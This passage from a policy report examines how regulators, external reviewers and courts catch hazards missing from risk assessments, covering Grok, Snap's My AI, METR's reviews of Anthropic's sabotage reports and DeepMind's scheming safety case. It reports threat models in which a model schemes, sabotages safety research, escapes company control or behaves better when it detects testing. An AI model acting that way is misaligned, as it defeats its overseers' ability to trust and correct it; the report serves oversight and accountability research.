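X's risk assessment covered the relevant harm, but its scope excluded Grok, the chatbot that produced the images. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. She wants the Commission to define related systems clearly so that platforms can't choose which products to leave out.

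X might reply that it added Grok's functions gradually and that no single one had a critical impact. The DSA doesn't define "critical impact", so the Commission's decision could help settle how much a company may change its platform before it has to reassess the risks. AI developers face a similar question whenever they give an existing model new tools.

xAI, the company that developed Grok, announced restrictions on image generation in January. In June, however, a Wired investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's own website, as reported in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly.

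The Commission has announced no findings about Grok more than ten months after opening the case. Its €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned other matters, including deceptive blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in the EU's General Court with support from the US Justice Department, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission can expect similar resistance if it fines an American AI developer.

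An EU ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people took effect in early December 2026. Regulators can enforce a ban without showing that a risk assessment was inadequate, but legislators can only ban a product once they know about the danger.

### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to far more companies than the DSA's strictest rules, including many small ones. Services that host users' content must do a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content, and the first assessments were due by 16 March 2025. Ofcom's guidance tells companies to assess 17 kinds of priority illegal content separately and keep a written record, so an official can quickly check whether a company has skipped one. Companies must also do a new assessment before making any significant change to a service's design or operation.

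In March 2025 Ofcom demanded records from the largest services and from some smaller ones that it considered risky. The message board 4chan didn't reply. On 13 October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000 for ignoring two requests, one for its illegal content risk assessment and one for details of its revenue. Ofcom added £100 a day for up to 60 days, for a possible total of

£20,000 + 60 × £100 = £26,000.

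The act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Ofcom can easily prove that a platform failed to supply a risk assessment, because it doesn't need to judge an assessment's quality. But the US-based platform 4chan sued Ofcom in an American court instead of complying. Ofcom also investigated several file-sharing sites that hadn't supplied their assessments, and some of them blocked British visitors, which protected people in Britain but didn't produce an assessment. Frontier AI developers would lose more money by leaving Britain, because they have many paying customers there.

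The act also lets Ofcom address risks that a company has left out of its assessment. If Ofcom finds that a company hasn't carried out a proper assessment, and has evidence of a risk of serious harm that the company isn't managing, it can decide that the company's safety duties apply as if the company had identified that risk itself. The company must then deal with the risk even before it completes a new assessment.

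The American frontier AI laws give regulators no equivalent power. If California's did, the attorney general could treat escape by AI agents as part of a developer's framework until the developer assessed it properly. The regulator would still need its own evidence of the risk, so this power works better for hazards that someone outside the company has already discovered.

### Snap's My AI

The UK data regulator's case against Snap is the only concluded case here that began with a company's assessment of a generative AI product. Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to its messaging app Snapchat in February 2023. In Britain, only paying subscribers could use it until Snap opened it to all users in April.

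Data protection law requires a company to complete an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The company must describe its plans for the data, consider whether they are necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and explain how it will reduce them. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled against a police force in the 2020 Bridges judgment on facial recognition, partly because the force's impact assessment was deficient.

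The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) investigated Snap's chatbot, My AI, and sent the company a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October 2023. It provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the chatbot's risks before launching it, particularly the risks to users aged 13 to 17. Its concerns included the use of teenagers' data for targeted advertising and the large-scale use of sensitive data. People may tell a chatbot about their health or sexuality without thinking about how the company will use the information.

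The notice was provisional and gave Snap a chance to respond. If the ICO had made it final, Snap might have had to stop offering My AI in the UK until it completed an adequate assessment.

In November 2023 Snap produced a revised assessment that described in more detail how My AI used data and examined the risks to teenagers more thoroughly. On 21 May 2024 the ICO announced that it had closed the investigation because it was satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law and that Snap had shown it had appropriate safeguards. The ICO issued no final enforcement notice or fine, but it called the case "a warning shot for industry" and said it would keep monitoring My AI.

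The clearest result of the ICO's case against Snap was a better risk assessment. Snap's chatbot, My AI, stayed available throughout the 15 months between its launch and the end of the case. In January 2024 Snap announced that parents would be able to stop the chatbot from replying to their teenagers, but the timing alone doesn't show that the ICO's notice prompted this.

The case also shows that a regulator can use a law that isn't about AI safety to address an AI hazard. But the ICO could address only some hazards, because it is concerned with what happens to people's data, so an assessment that ignored the possibility of My AI helping someone make a weapon could have passed.

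### Did products change, or only documents?

The cases took very different amounts of time to produce a result that the regulator accepted.

| Case | First public step by the regulator | Result the regulator accepted | Time taken | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | Information request, 17 April 2024 | Permanent withdrawal of the rewards, 5 August 2024 | 110 days | None |
| Snap's My AI | Preliminary notice, 6 October 2023 | Revised assessment, case closed 21 May 2024 | 228 days | None |
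| Temu | Information request, 28 June 2024 | Plan for a better assessment, 26 October 2026 | About 28 months | €200 million |
| Grok on X (EU case) | Formal investigation, 26 January 2026 | None by early December 2026 | More than 10 months so far | None so far |

The TikTok and Snap cases ended fastest, and neither led to a fine. In both, the regulator had threatened to take a new product off the market, which would have cost the company money straight away. TikTok suspended its rewards within a week of the first request, and Snap revised its assessment within two months of the notice. Temu, by contrast, could keep selling while the Commission investigated.

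This comparison suggests that threats to suspend a product work better than fines, but four cases are too few to establish that. The Temu case also required more work, because testing goods from thousands of sellers is a bigger task than checking the assessment of a single chatbot. The ICO had been investigating My AI before it published its notice, so the table understates how long that case took.

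Only the TikTok Lite case led to an obvious change in a product, and TikTok made that change by withdrawing the rewards rather than assessing them better. Regulators can also get product changes through consumer law, as a separate case against Temu shows. In November 2024 the Commission and national consumer authorities told Temu that its fake discounts, pressure selling and other practices broke consumer law. According to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026), the company has since made numerous changes to its website and app, and has committed to remove messages such as "almost sold out" and games that customers had to play before they could shop.

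That case took about two years, roughly as long as the one over Temu's risk assessment, but it produced changes that customers can see. The authorities could cite practices that the law already prohibited, without needing Temu to identify a risk, record it and choose a safeguard.

A better assessment can still lead to a safer product later. Once Temu acknowledges that its recommender system spreads illegal goods, it will find it harder to argue that it has no duty to change the system. But the Commission says that the risk of scam advertisements stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, even though Meta had identified it. A regulator that wants a safer product should therefore ask for specific safeguards along with the new assessment, as the AI Act allows the Commission to do for AI models.

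AI developers also replace their products much faster than marketplaces do. If a challenge to the assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex had begun at the model's release in February 2026 and taken as long as the Temu case, it would end in mid-2028, when hardly anyone would still be using the model. Such a case would achieve more if the regulator made the developer change how it searches for hazards in every new model.

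## Does independent review find hazards that developers missed?

Independent reviewers have found gaps in risk assessments by Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including ways a model could cause harm that the assessments didn't cover. In one case, Anthropic revised its report within a week of seeing the criticism.

In an external review, people who don't work for a developer examine its risk assessment. They can supply expertise that a regulator lacks, but they generally can't order the developer to do anything, and they often depend on it for access to the evidence.

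### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. To cause such harm, the model would need to understand its own situation and hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can. DeepMind's tests suggested that it couldn't do both.

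Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe an outside review of this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from published documents.

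Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. Two of them then searched for defeaters, specific doubts that would break a step of the argument if true. Each took one branch of the argument, checked every step in it, and criticised the other's findings. The team marked the defeaters on a diagram of the argument so readers could see what each one threatened.

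The reviewers questioned DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers pointed to two accidents that didn't require anyone to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it deployed faulty code.

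The team also brainstormed its own risk pathways, or ways a model used inside Google could cause severe harm, and developed four of them in detail. In one, staff hand more and more work to AI and check less of it, until they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice a serious error. This could happen with a model that has no hidden goals or stealth capabilities, so DeepMind's tests couldn't rule it out.

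### What fell outside the safety case

Before developing these pathways, the reviewers had examined what the safety case claimed to cover and found several gaps in its scope:

- **Ordinary mistakes.** DeepMind's researchers had discussed harm from AI errors elsewhere, but the company's safety framework didn't cover it. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case was supposed to.
- **Combined causes.** The framework treated misuse by people and misalignment, where a model has the wrong goals, as separate categories. It didn't cover a person misusing a model that was also misaligned.
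- **Where people would use the model.** The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- **What counts as severe harm.** DeepMind gave no threshold, so the reviewers had to choose their own.

Hazards with combined causes are easy to miss when a company divides its risk assessment into categories. The misuse team and the misalignment team can each do good work but assume that the other has dealt with hazards that involve both.

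These findings show that outsiders can spot hazards missing from a published safety case, but they don't establish that DeepMind overlooked those hazards internally. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the document to approve a release or had written it as research. DeepMind may have a fuller hazard analysis that they never saw. They don't report any changes DeepMind made in response.

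Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers map the risk pathways themselves before reading the developer's version, and then compare the two. They want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, and to supply a hazard log and argue that it is complete. If a developer must keep some evidence confidential, it should say that the evidence exists and explain its role. They also recommend several rounds of questions and answers. With closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing analysis.

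Many of the problems were visible on the first reading. When the team returned to its early notes at the end, it also found a few significant doubts it had never followed up, such as whether a model might have a partial ability to scheme. A quick reading by several people may therefore be worthwhile even when there is no time for a full review. Six people working full-time could put in four person-months in about three weeks.

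### What METR disputed and what Anthropic changed

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, has had much closer access to Anthropic. It has reviewed several of the company's risk reports, the first in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic said it largely agreed with that review and an internal one, though it didn't endorse every concern.

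The next report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It considered eight ways the model's actions could lead to a catastrophe, including secretly weakening safety research and escaping the company's control. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers asked more than two dozen questions and read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report.

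METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but disputed some of the evidence. METR thought the model might detect when it was being tested and behave better, which would make good test results less reassuring. It also objected that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model couldn't do long, complex work on its own.

METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February. Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Two of the dropped objections concerned omissions:

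- Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would arise mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good results. METR pointed out that they could also come from other stages of training.
- Anthropic had limited its overall conclusion to use of the model inside the company. METR noted that harmful behaviour might spread among copies outside and then reach the company, a possibility the report had assumed away.

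Anthropic didn't fix every omission. METR still wanted the report to say that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. If one did, Claude might have more opportunities for sabotage there, under weaker safeguards.

A second review that spring had less effect on the missing hazard. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating dangerous research because it couldn't fully replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing everyone, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

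METR expected Anthropic to correct a statement about the employee survey, because one of the 16 respondents had never directly answered the crucial question. But METR kept its objection about partial automation even in the version of its review that allowed for the expected changes. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone.

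By August, Anthropic was reporting how much AI had sped up its research. It may have done so without METR's prompting, but the change addressed the kind of risk METR had raised. In the public report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

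In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

Close access doesn't ensure that a reviewer will question the list of hazards. METR reviewed the August report's sections on automated research and misalignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noticed that the August report's core threat models left out cyberattacks, which he could see from its list of topics. He understood the argument that a cyberattack alone might not be catastrophic enough, but thought Anthropic needed to address the risk anyway.

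METR does not rely on a developer's list of hazards when it does its own assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risks of AI agents inside the companies. METR also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and, in October 2026, reported gaps in it.

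### New terms for access and publication

Both Anthropic and OpenAI announced closer arrangements with outside assessors in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR's team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

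OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| Review | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report and answers to questions | Redactions and a veto |
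| METR on Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Redactions and a veto |
| METR at Anthropic, terms announced October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Redactions, no veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Depends on the agreed scope | Redactions and requests for delay |

Anthropic didn't use its veto on the earlier reviews. It also made no redactions to the October one, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Still, a reviewer who knows a company can block publication may soften a criticism before the company asks, so removing the veto is an improvement.

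Redactions can still hide much of the evidence behind a review. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern when the evidence is about how to speed up AI research.

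METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe much of what was missing. Readers therefore know how far they are relying on METR's judgement, but they can't check that judgement. A regulator could if the law gave officials the unredacted review. An agreed scope, like OpenAI's, creates a different problem, because the assessor may never see the evidence that would reveal a missing hazard if the scope excludes the subject.

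### Which laws require outside review?

California's SB 53 and New York's law require large frontier developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but don't require them to use any. Illinois requires a yearly audit, and the EU Code of Practice generally requires signatories to have outside evaluators test their models.

| Law | Must outsiders review the developer's work? | From | May they question the list of hazards? |
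|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | The duty to describe outside assessment began on 1 January 2026 | Only if the developer agrees |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | The duty to describe outside assessment begins on 1 January 2027 | Only if the developer agrees |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yes, in a yearly audit | 1 January 2028 | The audit concerns compliance with the act |
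| EU Code of Practice | Usually, by testing the model | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The Code gives evaluators no express power to do so |

An Illinois auditor could report that a framework omits a topic the act names, such as a model evading oversight inside the company. A developer could also pay the auditor to search for other hazards, but the law wouldn't require it to.

Under the EU Code, outside evaluators test for systemic risks that the developer has already identified. The tests must include some open-ended exploration, which could reveal unexpected behaviour. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

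The EU's AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026. A score could help officials decide how much weight to give a favourable review, but it wouldn't broaden what the reviewer is asked to examine.

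Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

There may not be enough qualified people for all this work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The contributor notes in their study suggest that the field is small. Since working on the study, one writer has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives developers' confidential summaries.

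### How the Boeing 737 MAX escaped reassessment

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of the work of approving aircraft to manufacturers. At Boeing, some employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf. This uses the manufacturer's expertise and saves public money, but it works only if the FAA learns about important changes.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The original version was for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. The new version could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and one faulty sensor could trigger it.

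The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much work to delegate to Boeing said they didn't, so they had no reason to ask for a new assessment.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. However, the National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this hazard had left out an important cause, a faulty sensor reading, and the several alarms that reading would set off at the same time.

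A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Boeing employees who did the FAA's work also had divided loyalties, because Boeing could affect their careers while the FAA relied on their judgement. The House transportation committee's final report describes a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

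The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 now requires a manufacturer of large passenger aircraft to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, even where the FAA has delegated its work. The manufacturer must explain how the system can fail, submit a safety assessment, and report later design changes and discoveries that would materially alter what it has told the agency.

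A company that knowingly breaks these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum as in SB 53. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about this information on the company's behalf. The same act requires the FAA to approve new employees whom a manufacturer chooses to do its certification work. A $1 million fine is small for Boeing, so the duty to report changes probably matters more than the fine.

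AI developers change their products much more often than aircraft manufacturers do. A reviewer may assess a model that can only answer questions, and a month later the developer may let it run programs and send messages. A similar disclosure rule would require the developer to tell the reviewer about the change and explain why the earlier conclusion still held. METR's staff at Anthropic might notice such a change themselves, but a reviewer who receives only a finished document would not.

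### Who picks, pays and informs the reviewer?

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so the auditors had a reason not to upset their customers.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement with 473 plants. About half of the plants stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

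Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and plants under the new system also cut their pollution. The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed to the improvement.

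Measuring smoke is simpler than judging the risk of a new AI model, but who pays an expert can affect their judgement too. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 108 paid psychologists and psychiatrists assessed the same offenders' files. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than did those who believed they were working for the defence. The researchers had not asked anyone to favour a side, so the experts may have been sincere.

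In frontier AI, the developer usually picks the reviewer. Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose its four assessors. The developers in Illinois will presumably also hire their auditors. A regulator could instead assign reviewers from an approved list, or send its own staff, as the SAFE AI Act would. Random assignment would be difficult now because there are so few reviewers. METR alone appears in both companies' programmes.

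METR's funding creates less of a conflict of interest than that of Gujarat's old auditors. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over 11 weeks. A levy on developers could pay for more of this work without letting them choose who receives the money.

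Reviewers may also have social ties that create conflicts of interest. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that rules for financial auditors would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest.

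METR has criticized Anthropic publicly despite their social ties, writing that the company's evidence was inadequate and that a warning threshold might already have been crossed. But in each of its three main reviews of 2026, METR agreed that the overall risk was low. That may be correct, though outsiders can't rule out some bias when they can't see the evidence. A second reviewer with the same access and no social ties to the company would help.

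The developer also controls much of what a reviewer learns. When METR looked into the employee survey, it received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with staff who had given worrying answers. Employee-like access should reduce this problem because reviewers can look for records themselves, but they have to use that access. The independent adviser on the Nimrod supported a safety case without reading the reports behind it.

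### How much would a good reviewer miss?

The Gujarat experiment tested whether auditors reported what they measured, so it couldn't show whether they would find an unknown pollutant. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of how many missing hazards reviewers of AI risk assessments find.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent medical journal reviewers papers into which they had inserted nine major errors. On average the reviewers found about three, and training made little difference. The reviewers were reading a short paper in their spare time, so a team that spends months on a safety case should do better. Even so, a review that finds no missing hazards is weak evidence that the developer's assessment is complete.

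Researchers could run the same test on AI risk assessments. They would delete ten hazards from a thorough assessment, give the shortened version to several review teams, and compare how many of the ten each team found to see which methods worked better. Some teams could work from the document alone while others also questioned the developer's staff, which would show how much the extra access helped. The test couldn't measure how well reviewers find hazards that nobody has thought of, because researchers can only delete hazards they already know about.

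## Can affected people and campaign groups challenge a missing hazard in court?

Affected people and campaign groups have persuaded courts to overturn approvals for gas drilling and oil wells because the developer's assessment or consultation left something out. They can rarely do this with frontier AI, because the models don't need a regulator's approval and the main laws leave enforcement to officials.

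A court can order a company or a regulator to act, which an outside reviewer such as METR can't do. But the people bringing the case must first show that they are entitled to bring it and that the law required the missing analysis.

### Who may sue, and what can they attack?

The right to bring a particular case is called standing. In American federal courts, claimants must show that they face a concrete injury, that the conduct they object to causes it, and that a ruling could remedy it. English courts ask whether the claimant has a "sufficient interest" in the matter, a test that is easier for campaign groups to meet.

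American groups usually rely on injuries to their members to establish standing. In *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. NRC* (2024), groups opposed a planned nuclear waste storage site in New Mexico. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted their standing because they had members or employees who lived or worked a few miles from the site and feared radiation and falling property values. The groups lost the case on other grounds.

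If a regulator has accepted a risk assessment, outsiders can ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the regulator acted lawfully in accepting it, not whether the project is safe. If the regulator acted unlawfully, the court can cancel the acceptance, and the company then has to add what was missing before it can continue.

If no regulator has accepted the risk assessment, outsiders have to challenge the company directly. Judicial review generally doesn't cover private companies, so outsiders need another legal claim, such as breach of a statute that lets them sue. They also have to prove more of the facts themselves. Two cases about the same Australian gas project show how much harder it can be to challenge a company than a regulator's decision.

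### Two challenges to the Barossa gas project

Santos, an energy company, planned to drill eight wells in the Barossa gas field, about 138 km north of the Tiwi Islands. Before drilling, it needed the offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, to accept an environment plan. The plan had to evaluate "all the environmental impacts and risks", including those from accidents, and show that Santos had consulted everyone whose "functions, interests or activities" the drilling might affect.

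NOPSEMA accepted the plan in March 2022. Santos had not consulted the Munupi clan, whose traditional territory includes part of the sea north of the islands. Dennis Tipakalippa, a representative of the clan, sued in June. A judge set aside the acceptance in September, and all three appeal judges upheld that ruling in December, according to CommBar Matters' *Who must be consulted?*, an account by one of Tipakalippa's barristers.

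Santos's own plan did much to weaken its case. Tipakalippa's lawyer, Leikin (2022), pointed out in *First Respondent's Outline of Submissions* that the 590-page document repeatedly described the islanders' connection to the sea and acknowledged that an oil spill would concern Indigenous people. Yet Santos didn't list the islanders among the people to consult or explain why it had left them out. The appeal judges held that the clan had interests the drilling might affect, so Santos should have consulted its members.

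The plan had omitted a group of people, which can also lead to missed hazards, because people who fish in a stretch of sea may know about dangers that a company's engineers don't. Michael Lee, one of the appeal judges, reasoned that the law must define interests broadly enough "to obtain available input into the possible risks". Tipakalippa only had to show that Santos had skipped a required step in looking for such dangers, and didn't have to identify one. Santos carried out new consultations, and NOPSEMA accepted a revised drilling plan in December 2023.

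Simon Munkara and two other islanders then challenged the project's export pipeline. They argued that there were significant new risks to ancient sites on the seabed and to spiritual beings in the surrounding sea, so Santos had to revise the pipeline plan before laying the pipe. They didn't challenge NOPSEMA's 2020 decision to accept the plan.

In *Munkara v Santos* (2024), Justice Natalie Charlesworth dismissed the case because the claimants hadn't proved it. She found only a negligible chance that the pipeline would disturb archaeological objects. The islanders disagreed about the spiritual beings, and she wasn't satisfied that the claimants' beliefs were held widely enough. She also criticised how an expert and a lawyer on the islanders' side had gathered some of the evidence. The Environmental Defenders Office, the legal charity that represented the islanders, later had to pay Santos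 about A$9 million in costs.

Tipakalippa won by showing that the regulator had no proper basis for its decision, while Munkara had to prove that the missing risks were real. Outsiders will usually find the second task much harder, because the company has most of the data.

### Contentions of omission in nuclear licensing

American nuclear law has a procedure for contesting a missing analysis. When a company applies for a reactor licence, anyone whose interests the decision may affect can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a hearing. They must submit at least one admissible "contention", or specific objection. A licensing board, usually made up of a lawyer and two technical experts, decides whether to admit it.

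To get a contention admitted, the challenger must do six things:

1. State the specific issue of law or fact.
2. Briefly explain the basis for it.
3. Show that it falls within the scope of the proceeding.
4. Show that it matters to a finding the NRC has to make.
5. Give the facts or expert opinions that support it, with sources.
6. Show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by citing the disputed parts of the application or by identifying what the law requires and the application lacks.

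A claim that required information is missing is called a contention of omission. It is easier to support than other contentions because the challenger only has to show that the applicant didn't perform a required analysis, and doesn't have to predict what the analysis would have found.

The applicant can defeat such a contention by supplying the analysis. The NRC established this in a 2002 decision, CLI-02-28, on Duke Energy's application to renew the licences of the McGuire and Catawba power plants in the Carolinas. Two campaign groups objected that Duke's analysis of severe accidents ignored a government-funded study of how the reactors' containment buildings might fail. Duke then submitted further analysis that used the study. The NRC ruled that a contention of omission becomes moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide, once the applicant supplies the missing information. If the groups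 thought Duke had used the study badly, they had to file a new or amended contention saying exactly how.

Long Mott Energy wants to build four gas-cooled reactors in Texas, and San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, a local environmental group, asked for a hearing. In January 2026, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026) granted the group standing because it had members living within 50 miles of the site, one of them less than four miles away.

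The company argued that the 50-mile rule didn't suit its reactors because their design prevents a meltdown. The board replied that it couldn't rely on the company's safety claims before anyone had determined they were correct. Under NRC precedent, a board deciding standing assumes an accident happens and asks whom it would affect.

Waterkeeper was less successful on the missing hazard. Its expert, the physicist Edwin Lyman, said the reactors' fuel had proved stable only up to 1,600°C, while an accident could heat it to nearly 2,000°C. NRC rules require a company to identify the research it still needs to do and schedule it to finish before construction ends. Long Mott's application had no schedule for testing the fuel. The company filed one about six weeks after Waterkeeper's petition, and the board held that there was no longer a genuine dispute about whether a schedule existed.

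Waterkeeper also argued that the company couldn't finish the tests by 2033, when it expected to complete construction, but the board called this speculation. The board admitted only part of an objection about the company's finances, so Waterkeeper won a hearing on that issue but not on fuel. The application now includes a schedule that it previously lacked, and Waterkeeper has asked to amend its fuel contention in response.

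Evidence that an assessment is incomplete may not be enough. The groups in *Beyond Nuclear* cited a Stanford University report to argue that the waste store's application had understated earthquake risks. The NRC refused to admit the contention because the report identified no nearby earthquake more recent than the government survey the applicant had used, and the D.C. Circuit found that reasonable. The court added that Beyond Nuclear couldn't challenge the licence because the NRC had never admitted it as a party. In 2025, the Supreme Court likewise held in *NRC v. Texas*, another waste storage case, that non-parties couldn't challenge the licence.

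### How the NRC changed hearings in 2026

The NRC finalised new rules for contested hearings on 30 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most cases should take about a year and the simplest about six months. Hearings will start soon after a board admits a contention, rather than after NRC staff finish their technical review. The rule applies to hearing opportunities that open 30 days or more after its official publication, which the NRC expected in early November.

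As proposed in March, the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) would have made challengers provide more evidence at the outset. A contention based on new information would normally have been due within 30 days of that information. The law firm Pillsbury said the proposal didn't materially change the tests for standing or admissibility.

Faster hearings benefit applicants, and an early hearing could reveal a gap while there is still time to change the design. But a small group that has to find an expert could struggle to meet the deadlines. An applicant may keep adding to its documents during the hearing, as Long Mott did, and each addition can force the group to write a new contention.

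The NRC has also changed the timing of the hearings it must hold on certain reactor licences even when nobody objects. It used to hold them at the end, to check that its staff had reviewed the application properly. Exchange Monitor (2026) reported that under the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), they take place early in the review, when the agency says public input is most informative. The nuclear watchdog group TMIA objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* that the hearing now precedes the safety review it was supposed to check. The objection seems fair, because nobody at the hearing can check the safety review for gaps before it has been done.

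### Does an assessment have to cover terrorism?

A contention of omission, a claim that an analysis is missing, can succeed only if the law requires that analysis. US appeals courts have disagreed about whether the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major decisions, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider terrorist attacks.

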